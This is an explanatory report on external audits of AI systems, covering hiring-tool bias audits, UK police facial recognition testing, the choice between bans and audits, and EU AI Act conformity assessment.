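# External audits of AI systems: what they can certify and how auditors are chosen

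## What an external audit of an AI system is

An external audit of an AI system is a structured examination of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, by a body that neither built the system nor uses it. Some governments that worry about a use of AI allow it on condition that an outsider examines it, rather than forbid it. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the European Union requires independent audits of very large online platforms (Groves, 2024, *Code & conduct*). *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably in some places and as distinct terms in others, so it helps to define them with an example.

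Suppose an employer wants to buy a tool that scores applicants' CVs, and its recruiters will look only at the applicants with the highest scores. The vendor promises that the tool is accurate, unbiased and lawful, but the employer has no way to check. An outside examiner could vouch for some of this. With enough access, the examiner could measure whether the tool scores women's CVs lower than men's, or check whether the vendor ever tested for that. Finding out whether high scorers go on to do the job well would require performance records that the vendor may not have. Nobody can vouch that the tool is "unbiased" without qualification, because the answer depends on which groups and which measure the examiner picks, on the software version, and on who applies.

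### Who does the examining

The vendor's own staff can review the tool by reading the code and questioning the engineers who wrote it, without disclosing trade secrets to outsiders. Internal review sometimes works. In 2015 it led Amazon to halt a CV-screening system that discriminated, as Farley and Lansang (2025) write in *AI Auditing*. They object to relying on it because the company picks the standard, may pick one that the system already meets, and can keep a bad result to itself.

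The employer can also review the tool before buying it, by questioning the vendor and trying the software on last year's applications. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024), published questions for employers considering such a purchase. An employer has its own reasons to check carefully, but it sees what the vendor chooses to show and checks on its own behalf, so its approval gives applicants little assurance.

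A third-party audit is done by someone with no part in making or using the tool. Some auditors are invited and have a contract and access to code and records, while others are uninvited and test the tool from outside, as any member of the public could. The terms for these two groups vary, which causes confusion. Farley and Lansang call the uninvited auditors "third-party" and the hired ones "external", while Groves calls an audit that a company commissions "second-party". Invited and uninvited audits both count as external in the sense defined above, as long as the auditor works against stated criteria.

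Uninvited auditors can only guess at the training data, and the company can shut them out, as Facebook did in August 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Hired auditors see far more, but they have a reason to please the client, who could hire them again. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree, which depends on who decides which systems are audited, what questions are asked and whether the findings are published.

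### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

An evaluation is a measurement, without a judgment about whether the result is good enough. A laboratory runs 10,000 test CVs through the tool, half with men's names and half with women's, and finds that the tool shortlists 30% of the men and 27% of the women. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected at the highest rate, is 27/30, or 0.90.

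An auditor judges the measurement, together with any relevant records and interviews, against a criterion. In American hiring the usual criterion is the four-fifths rule, under which regulators may scrutinise a tool with an impact ratio below 0.8. The tool passes this test for gender on those CVs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines evidence to give assurance that information is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard. It uses "verification" for the narrower job of confirming one specific claim.

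An audit leads to certification if an outside body formally states that the tool meets a published set of requirements. An audit report can run to fifty pages of findings and reservations. A certificate reduces these to a positive result that a buyer can keep on file, and it tends to leave out the reservations.

Accreditation is a finding by a separate body, usually a national one, that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial. The accreditor does not examine the CV tool, so a vendor can truthfully say that "an accredited laboratory tested our product" even if the product failed.

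### Object, criteria, evidence, conclusion

Every audit has an object (the thing examined), criteria, evidence and a conclusion. In the summer of 2020, for example, a team from Northeastern University audited pymetrics, a company whose screening tool scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit.

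The auditors examined how pymetrics trained and tested the models in its standard screening product before releasing them. Their criteria were the company's own claims, chiefly that every released model satisfied the four-fifths rule for two gender groups and five racial or ethnic groups. They agreed in advance not to question the choice of rule. Their evidence included source code, eight of the working files in which pymetrics staff build models, the full data from one client's project, and a live demonstration. They also fed in manipulated training data, as a dishonest client might, to see whether a biased model could pass the checks.

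The auditors concluded that the code applied the rule correctly and did not feed demographic data into the models, and they could not get a biased model through without it being flagged. However, they found that no software lock stopped an employee from uploading a model without running the bias test. The company relied instead on human safeguards, a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors judged reasonable.

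Wilson and colleagues also list what they did not examine. They did not assess whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. They did not test combined groups, such as Black men or Asian women, versions that pymetrics had customised for particular clients, or the company's yearly re-testing of models already in use. They also left out security, which a separate, accredited certification body audited twice a year against ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. Pymetrics could truthfully call itself independently audited because of either review, but a buyer would have learned nothing about bias from the security audits.

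For the employer with the CV tool, the choice of object would change the certificate roughly as follows.

| Object | What the auditor examines | What a favourable certificate could state |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Scores for a set of test CVs | On these CVs, this version shortlists women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men |
| Whole system | The model, the cut-off score, the recruiters' decisions and the real applicants | At this employer, over these months, hiring met the same threshold |
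| Management process | Procedures and records | The vendor tests every version for bias before release |
| Company | Governance, security and conduct across all products | The vendor meets a stated standard for managing risk |

A vendor can follow its testing procedure fully and still sell a hiring tool that shortlists few women, if the procedure requires a test but sets no pass mark.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes pymetrics' records for about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and a pooled figure can hide a bad result in one job behind a good result in another.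 Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a ratio under 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. That share is corrected for running many tests at once; without the correction, it is 17.6%. Only about 40% of applicants had reported their race, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

These findings are consistent with the 2020 audit, in which the Northeastern team confirmed that pymetrics checked its models against a reference group before release. Bommasani and colleagues counted the outcomes for people who applied after that.

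*Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines a similar case at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency in Spain, where women made up 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired. An audit of that final outcome would find no significant disparity. Following candidates through the whole pipeline revealed five significant disparities, including a shortlisting ratio of 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and pay gaps within 15 of 20 sectors. The paper argues that narrow and broad audits typically differ in this way. Two hiring cases can't establish that, but they give a buyer enough reason to check what was audited before reading the rest of a certificate.

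For the most capable general-purpose models, Brundage and colleagues want an even broader audit that examines the developer as a whole, because risk also arises from its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only in-house. An auditor who tested only the public product would miss all of that. A drawback of the broader audit is that a rejected job applicant cannot learn from a certificate about a company's governance how a particular tool assessed her CV.

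### The people involved

The auditor examines the auditee, which is a company or public body. An accreditor, where one exists, vouches for the auditor. For the CV tool, the auditee could be the vendor that provides it or the employer that deploys it, and lawmakers have to choose between them. According to Groves, New York's drafters first put the audit duty on vendors and later moved it to employers.

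A regulator may write the criteria, punish those who ignore them, and also do the auditing. The ICO audited several makers of recruitment tools, with their consent, and made almost 300 recommendations, all of which the companies accepted at least in part. Its criteria came from data protection law, so its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* covers such questions as whether a tool processes personal information fairly and whether its maker collects more than necessary.

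Applicants have the most at stake but usually no part in the contract. In the pymetrics audit, the university and the company signed the agreement, which called for a report for pymetrics' clients. The auditors put the contract online and published their findings, which is more than applicants can generally expect. Groves recommends that lawmakers consult affected communities when they set the standards, and that people have a way to challenge an audit's result. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

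### A short history

AI auditing grew from two separate strands. The older one began with outsiders looking for discrimination and did not involve certificates. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the method to labour-market experiments, the best known of which is a 2004 study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. The researchers answered real job advertisements with matched, fictitious applications, some under typically White names and others under typically Black ones, and compared how many callbacks each set received.

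The same method works for software, since a tester can send a program thousands of inputs and compare the outputs. Anulekha Nandi of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes an early example in which the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for White-sounding ones.

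Two investigations made the approach famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported systematic bias against defendants of colour (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025). The finding started a long dispute over what fairness means. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that classify faces by gender, and found that the programs misclassified darker-skinned women most often. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji published a follow-up in 2019. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* cites the 2018 and 2019 studies as evidence that public, repeatable audits change how vendors behave.

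These results describe software as it stood in 2016 and 2018, not the error rates of products on sale today. Auditors still use the method, and its main drawback is still that researchers have mostly built such audits by hand and run them once.

The second strand consists of audits that a law requires or a developer agrees to. New York's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was by Groves's account the first law to mandate bias audits of algorithms. California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, and that Senate Bill 813 provides for independent verification organisations, which are auditors the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, describes the scheme as voluntary. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters'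 page for *SB 813* (2026), the state agency in charge has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating these organisations.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly given outsiders access by private agreement. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This report calls these tests evaluations because the testers measured what a model does and did not judge whether it complied with a standard. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually negotiate each contract separately and can influence the timing, the scope and what becomes public. They propose graded levels of assurance so that readers can tell a limited check from a thorough one.

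*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a scoping review from August 2026, partly addresses how much of what is called AI auditing involves an outside auditor. The review screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on "system integration audits", which go beyond the model to examine how the parts of a system work with one another and with their surroundings. Aviation has had such audits since the 1960s, and its auditors are external and follow an established standard.

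Most of the AI audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed lacked an external, independent auditor. Nearly 75% took an internal approach, fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor" for anyone, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. About two-thirds were concepts or proposals not yet applied. Davis and colleagues conclude that the audits in their sample resemble evaluations more than formal audits. They attribute much of this to access, because the people who can reach the data and the model tend to work for the company. Their search, which ended in November 2024, drew mainly on academic databases, so the percentages describe what researchers write about auditing and may not reflect the audits that companies pay for.

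## Deciding whether to ban a use or require an audit

The choice between a ban and an audit usually concerns a particular use of a technology rather than the whole technology. The same face-matching software can unlock a phone for its owner or scan everyone who walks down a shopping street, and a parliament could reasonably allow one use and forbid the other.

### The case for requiring an audit

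Harm often depends on how people build and configure a system. Bommasani and colleagues found that pymetrics' tool had an adverse impact in only about a tenth of the positions they could assess. A ban would have removed the tool from the other nine-tenths too. An audit can, at least in principle, identify the positions where the tool has an adverse impact.

A ban also gives up the good uses of a system and the knowledge that testing produces. British police use face search partly to identify missing or dead people when other methods would not work, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned. Without that test, the public would not know that the software wrongly matched Black women far more often than White men. Nobody in Britain would have needed to know this under a ban, but the finding is also useful to anyone else who is thinking of buying the product.

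Conditions are also easier to revise than bans. A police force can change a software setting in an afternoon, whereas the EU needed a new regulation to add two prohibitions to its AI Act. But those who have to meet a condition can lobby to loosen it, as UK police forces did.

Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University of London, criticises calls for bans and moratoria on police AI, which he sees as part of a historical pattern among campaign groups. In the debate about frontier models, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter asking the Senate to make independent audits mandatory. They also want the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards.

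### The case for a ban

Some uses of AI would wrong people even if the system made no errors. If street cameras identified every passer-by correctly, police could keep a list of everyone who attended a demonstration. An auditor who reduced the error rate would be certifying a more accurate version of the use that opponents object to. Gikay says that the barrister Matthew Ryder supports a blanket ban on facial recognition in public spaces, and that Amnesty International wants to prohibit predictive policing tools.

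Defenders of conditional use can reasonably answer that conditions need not be about accuracy. A law can limit whom police may search for and require a judge's permission. But most of the protection then comes from these legal limits, and the auditor only checks whether police followed them.

Other uses rest on doubtful science. In the AI Act, EU lawmakers banned systems that infer emotions at work or in schools. They cited serious concerns about the scientific basis, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. An auditor could check that such a tool labels the same scowl "angry" every time, or that it does so equally often for men and women. Neither check would establish that the person was angry. Lawmakers could instead require vendors to prove a tool's validity before selling it, which would effectively ban these tools unless the science improved. However,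 someone might accept weak proof.

Some harms are also permanent. An annual audit comes too late for someone whose intimate images are already circulating. Testing before release helps, but only with failures the testers thought to look for.

A certificate may also make a bad practice look respectable. A police chief or employer can cite it in answer to every objection, including those the auditor never examined. This seems most serious when the audit is narrow and the objection is broad. The opposite risk is that a use is neither banned nor audited, which leaves the public without protection or evidence.

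### How the EU AI Act does both

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans practices that lawmakers describe as "particularly harmful and abusive". Uses on a separate high-risk list remain legal if they meet conditions such as risk management, human oversight and a conformity assessment. For most uses on the list, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The conditions for this list apply from December 2027.

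Often some uses of a technology are banned while others require an audit. Police may not use AI to identify people in public spaces in real time, except for a few purposes such as finding an abducted person or stopping an imminent terrorist attack, and even these need authorisation. Searching recorded footage afterwards is a high-risk use. Likewise, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, while most other emotion recognition is high-risk. The doubts about the science of emotion recognition apply in every setting, but workers and pupils are in a weak position to refuse it.

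The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more prohibitions in July 2026. One is aimed at "nudifier" tools, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a nude. It covers realistic images, video or audio, made without explicit consent, of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. The other covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material.

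The lawmakers did not record why they chose a ban over an audit regime, but their reasons for the ban leave little for an auditor to check. They treat non-consensual intimate images as sexual violence. On that view, every image a nudifier successfully produces is a harm, and a more effective nudifier does more harm. They also cite lasting psychological damage and abuse at scale, which a later audit finding could not undo, and they wanted the rules to be clear to providers.

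The ban is less absolute for general-purpose image generators. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for such material. A provider also breaks it if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such output without significant technical modification and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Checking this requires testing the generator, so lawmakers exempted red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) that checks compliance with the ban on child abuse material, where national law permits it.

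In effect, the EU bans nudifier apps and allows general image generators only if they meet a safety condition, which no outsider has to check before sale. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Medical imaging and images made with the person's explicit consent remain legal.

### Police facial recognition in the UK

British police already use facial recognition in two main ways. In a live deployment, cameras scan a crowd and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a still image, such as one from a doorbell camera, and the software returns similar faces from a database of custody photos. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, has tested several of the programs involved. It calls its tests evaluations, but it also judged the results against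 written criteria for "equitability", so the tests are close to audits of the software.

Tony Mansfield of NPL led the 2023 test of NeoFace, a program made by the Japanese company NEC and used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers, mostly film and television extras with some teenage police cadets, walked past the cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). Police kept the volunteers off that day's watchlists to avoid disrupting the operation. NPL later replayed the video against about 178,000 custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. A list this large produces more errors than a normal one, which makes differences between groups easier to see.

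The results depended on the match threshold, the similarity score above which the software declares a match. At the default of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers whose photos were on the list. With a watchlist of 10,000, roughly the size the Metropolitan Police had used, Mansfield expected it to wrongly flag about 1 in 6,000 passers-by, or about six people on a day when 35,000 walk past. The software recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90%, a gap that just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

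At a looser threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly matched 33 volunteers. Of these, 22 were Black, eight were Asian and three were White, although White volunteers had made 45% of the walks. At 0.64 it wrongly matched nobody, but recognised only 79% of the people it should have. Mansfield judged the software equitable at 0.6 and above, and advised police to keep the threshold in that range where operationally possible.

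In simulated retrospective searches, NeoFace ranked the right person first every time, so the official summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, reported no demographic variation for that use. That result did not cover searches of the Police National Database, which ran on different software, made by Cognitec, though a reader could easily have applied it to police face search in general. The database holds about 19 million custody photos, and police forces search it some 25,000 times a month. It had offered face search since 2013. The Home Office commissioned independent testing in winter 2023, and NPL reported in October 2025.

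For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers reused photos of 401 of the volunteers. They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a reference set of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 for people who were not. Any match above the threshold in the second group of searches is false.

| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False matches, White | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, Black women |
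|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, Black men had a false match in only 0.4% of searches, so a tester who looked only at race would have missed where false matches were concentrated. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the rate of correct matches then differed by race. The software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers it should have, 91.3% of the White ones and 86.9% of the Black ones.

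The person at risk from a false match is usually someone in the database who may become a suspect because they resemble the person in the doorbell video. Making the algorithm fairer would not change the mix of people police search for, which NPL found can affect who turns up in the results more than the software's bias does.

#### What police changed

The Home Office says that, at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where a correct match existed. In NPL's figures, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, the range in which the racial gap appears.

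The ministry responded by buying a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) states that NPL found settings at which the replacement is highly accurate with no significant demographic variation. Police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. The ministry may not have needed a new supplier. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias.

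Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* draws on documents that make this response look less prompt. Police had known of the bias for more than a year. They had at one point adopted a stricter threshold that reduced it, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and got the old threshold restored.

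The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard about the bias only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Two elected police and crime commissioners, speaking for their association, the APCC, said the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place".

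Essex Police acted sooner, pausing its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, Biometric Update reported. The force now cites two independent studies of its software, one by Cambridge University and one by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) (Essex Police, 2026). NPL (2026) ran the software, Corsight's Apollo 4, on the dataset from 2022. The official summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists three thresholds that NPL considered (50, 55 and 63) and reports no statistically significant differences between groups at 55 and 63.

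#### What the tests could not settle

The fall from 56% to 14% could mean that most of the lost leads were wrong, or that correct matches from blurry images score too low to pass a strict threshold. NPL's figures don't show which, because the volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well posed, whereas police often search with stills from CCTV or a dashcam. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test set, which gives every search more chances of a false match.

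The biggest gap is that NPL excluded human review from the Cognitec test. The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and then an investigating officer look at every possible match before anyone acts on it. These reviewers might catch nearly all the false matches, or they might defer to the computer. The test can't show which, so it was sensible to request an inspection.

NPL also did not try to judge whether police should scan crowds at all. It estimated that about 132,000 people passed the cameras in the five deployments of 2022. A lower false alert rate will not change the mind of someone who objects to scanning those crowds.

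### Places that banned it

San Francisco's legislators took that objection as decisive in 2019 and barred city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. They did not need error rates by group to decide this. But a ban still needs enforcing, and The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's prior approval, and a year later it replaced this near-ban with conditions. The software must have scored at least 98% for correct matches in tests by the federal standards institute NIST, with little variation between demographic groups. This standard is clearer than any British police had to meet, because the legislature set the pass mark before anyone knew the result. But the score still measures accuracy on test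 photos, not in officers' actual searches. San Francisco avoided that problem by banning police use of the software, but its police lost whatever help it might have given them in solving crimes.

### Between a ban and an audit

A moratorium forbids a use until someone has tested it or written rules for it. Gikay lists the academics Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray and the campaign group Big Brother Watch among those who have asked for one on facial recognition. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that civil liberties groups called for a pause in the national rollout after the Cognitec results. A moratorium is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. Without one, a police force that has used software for years has little reason to hurry a test.

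A strict moratorium can make it harder to collect the evidence needed to decide whether to lift it. Mansfield's team filmed its volunteers during real police operations, which a complete halt would have prevented. Once the footage existed, NPL could test Corsight's software on it without sending anyone out on the street. A workable moratorium therefore probably needs an exception for trials. It should also state in advance what result would end it, so that lifting it doesn't depend on a change in politics.

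A supervised trial fills part of this gap. Each EU country must have at least one "regulatory sandbox" running by August 2027, in which a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. The plan can include tests in real conditions. Such a trial can show how staff respond to a system's suggestions, which NPL's replayed videos could not. However, staff who know a regulator is watching may check matches more carefully than usual.

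Requiring approval before release is stricter, because the system stays illegal until an examiner passes it. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced a bill along these lines, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026 (Targeted News Service carried his announcement). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced AI models, with independent verification organisations involved in the evaluations. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that social media had shown what happens when Congress lets technology firms regulate themselves.

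Hashim and colleagues compare it with two other bills, neither of which has become law. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

How well a testing requirement works depends heavily on what happens if the examiner is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, criticised a framework that relied on mandatory testing by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the deadline passed before testing was complete. The requirement would therefore ensure full testing before release only if CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines. A licence avoids this problem if developers cannot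 release a model until the regulator approves it, but an understaffed regulator would then delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

Licensing is also better suited to harms that an examiner can test for before a model's release, such as helping people to build weapons. An examiner can't test whether the model will treat job applicants fairly at a particular warehouse until the employer has chosen the cut-off score, which happens after release.

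### Four questions for the decision

*Does the objection depend on measurable performance?* If people object that a system makes mistakes, or makes them mostly about Black women, a test can find the problem and a better product can reduce it. If they would object even to a system that worked perfectly, as with nudifiers, the choice is between a ban and legal limits on who may use it and for what. People object to police facial recognition for both reasons. The debate may persist because one side keeps presenting better error rates to opponents who mainly object to something else.

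The choice between a ban and an audit depends partly on whether a valid test exists. Face matching can be tested, within limits, because the tester knows who each volunteer is and can count the mistakes. For emotion inference, there is no agreed way to find out what a person really felt. If a test could be developed but hasn't been, as with grainy CCTV stills, a moratorium that allows trials makes sense. The case for a ban is much stronger when nobody can describe what a valid test would look like.

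The harder a use's failures are to reverse, the less a lawmaker should rely on periodic audits of a system already in operation, and the more on approval beforehand. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom a CV tool wrongly rejected, if someone notices the error. Police can release an innocent person they have arrested, but they can't give back the lost night or the lost job. An intimate image may never be taken down.

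*Will anyone act on a bad result?* Lawmakers tend to consider this question last or assume the answer. Police chiefs in Britain had a fix for a known bias but dropped it when it produced fewer leads, and no law prevented them. A legislator who chooses an audit over a ban can guard against this by setting the consequence in advance, for example that a force must stop searching if false matches for any group exceed a set rate. The legislator can also have the results sent to a regulator at the same time as to the police.

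## Finding out what a certificate covers

A vendor that advertises "certified AI" may have any of four quite different documents in mind.

| Document | What it covers | Who wrote the criteria | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU declaration of conformity, sometimes with an outside assessor's certificate | One AI system, checked against the AI Act's requirements | EU lawmakers, with the detail in technical standards | How a particular buyer uses the system |
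| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The way an organisation manages its AI work | International standards bodies | Whether any one system is accurate or fair |
| Illinois audit report | A large developer's compliance with one section of a state law | State lawmakers and the developer itself | Whether the developer's safety rules are strict enough |
| Outside review of a company's safety claims | The claims that the reviewer checked | Mostly the company | Anything the company did not claim |

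The employer with the CV tool would not come across an Illinois audit report, because the Illinois law applies only to companies that train the largest models. The other documents could all appear in a hiring vendor's brochure. The 2020 audit of pymetrics, for instance, reviewed the company's own claims.

### The EU's conformity assessment

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to show before sale that the system meets requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. Article 43 determines who checks this. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the article as it has stood since July 2026.

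For most uses on the high-risk list, the provider does the whole assessment alone. Under this procedure, which Annex VI calls internal control, the provider first checks that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) follows the Act's rules. It then uses the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. If all three checks succeed, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years in case an authority asks for it, and puts the CE mark on the product.

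CV screening, exam grading, credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits all follow this route. So does software that helps police estimate whether someone will reoffend, or helps officials examine asylum claims. Nobody outside the company has to look at these systems before they go on sale. New York City's law on hiring tools is stricter on this point because it requires an outside auditor.

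The other procedure, in Annex VII, uses a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It may look inside the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. A system that passes gets a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which lasts up to four years for uses on the high-risk list. The name is accurate, since the notified body starts from the provider's paperwork and may never run the system if the provider's tests look adequate.

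Afterwards, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system, and the provider must tell it about any change that could affect compliance. Under either procedure, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

#### Which biometric systems need an outsider

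Biometric systems are the only ones on the high-risk list that can need a notified body. The listed biometric systems identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive or protected characteristics, or infer their emotions. The list does not include software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as the software that unlocks a phone for its owner.

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that spell out the Act's requirements. A biometric provider that has fully applied them can either assess its own system or use an outside assessor, called a notified body. It must use a notified body if it applied only part of a standard, or if neither standards nor the Commission's substitute for them ("common specifications") exist. If the standards are still missing when the rules start to apply, every biometric provider will therefore need a notified body, though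 many will be able to do without one once the standards arrive.

A provider can normally pick any notified body. If the customer is a police force or an immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority, the regulator for products already on sale, acts as the notified body instead. The European Data Protection Supervisor has that role for EU institutions. But Article 43 gives regulators this role only when the provider uses the notified-body procedure. On a plain reading, a company that sells face-search software to the police may still do its own assessment if it has fully applied the standards. No outside body comparable to Britain's National Physical Laboratory would then have to test the software before officers used it.

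In an emergency that poses an imminent threat to life, police can start using a system before they have authorisation, but they must request it without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

#### AI inside other products

AI in a product that other EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a toy, goes through that product's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. The AI counts as high-risk only if the other law requires an outside assessment of the product. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026), all of whom work for Germany's national accreditation body, object that this classification neglects the risks specific to AI.

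The July amendments also clarified that a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. Manufacturers who follow harmonised standards can still avoid an outside assessment, provided the product law allows it and the standards they follow also cover the AI requirements.

If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model and that system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is generally responsible for the assessment and assigns the work to a notified body. For AI inside very large online platforms, regulators start from the audits that the Digital Services Act already requires.

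#### What the CE mark states

The CE mark is the provider's own statement that the system meets the requirements. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, and the provider must also give the number in any advertising that mentions the mark. A buyer of stand-alone AI software who finds no number can reasonably infer that the provider assessed the system itself.

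For the CV tool, a CE mark will mean that the vendor has checked its own product and accepted legal responsibility for the result. The mark gives no impact ratio, and it can't cover the cut-off score that an employer picks later, which may determine how many women reach the shortlist.

The buyer can also check the EU's database of high-risk systems, where providers enter copies of the declaration and any certificate. For biometric and other systems used in policing, migration and border control, the entry omits the certificate and goes into a section closed to the public. The public will therefore find it hardest to learn who assessed a system in the areas where people have the least choice about being subject to it.

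### The argument over self-assessment

In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Weizenbaum Institute, Berlin, 2025), Berendt, Danos and colleagues write that self-certification "contradicts basic principles of independent oversight" and call for mandatory third-party audits. They also criticise how Europe's standards are written by two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Large international companies can afford to take part, while civil society groups often have only observer status, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto the outcome. If the critics are right about who dominates the committees, a provider could end up assessing its own system against a standard that its own industry wrote.

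Two of the paper's nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing and certification company, and mandatory audits would bring such companies business. But the paper's argument applies to any internal review, because a company that finds a problem just before a launch has a reason to decide that the problem is small.

Lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because, according to the preamble to the original Act of 2024, professional certifiers had their experience in product safety and the risks here are of a different kind. An assessor who knows how to test a lift may be little help in judging whether a CV tool is fair. Self-assessment is also cheaper, and small companies don't have to wait for one of the few qualified assessors.

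A provider that assesses itself is still subject to outside control. Regulators can demand its documentation and its training and test data, and can get the source code if those prove insufficient. But they do this after the system is on sale, and only if they have a reason to look and enough staff.

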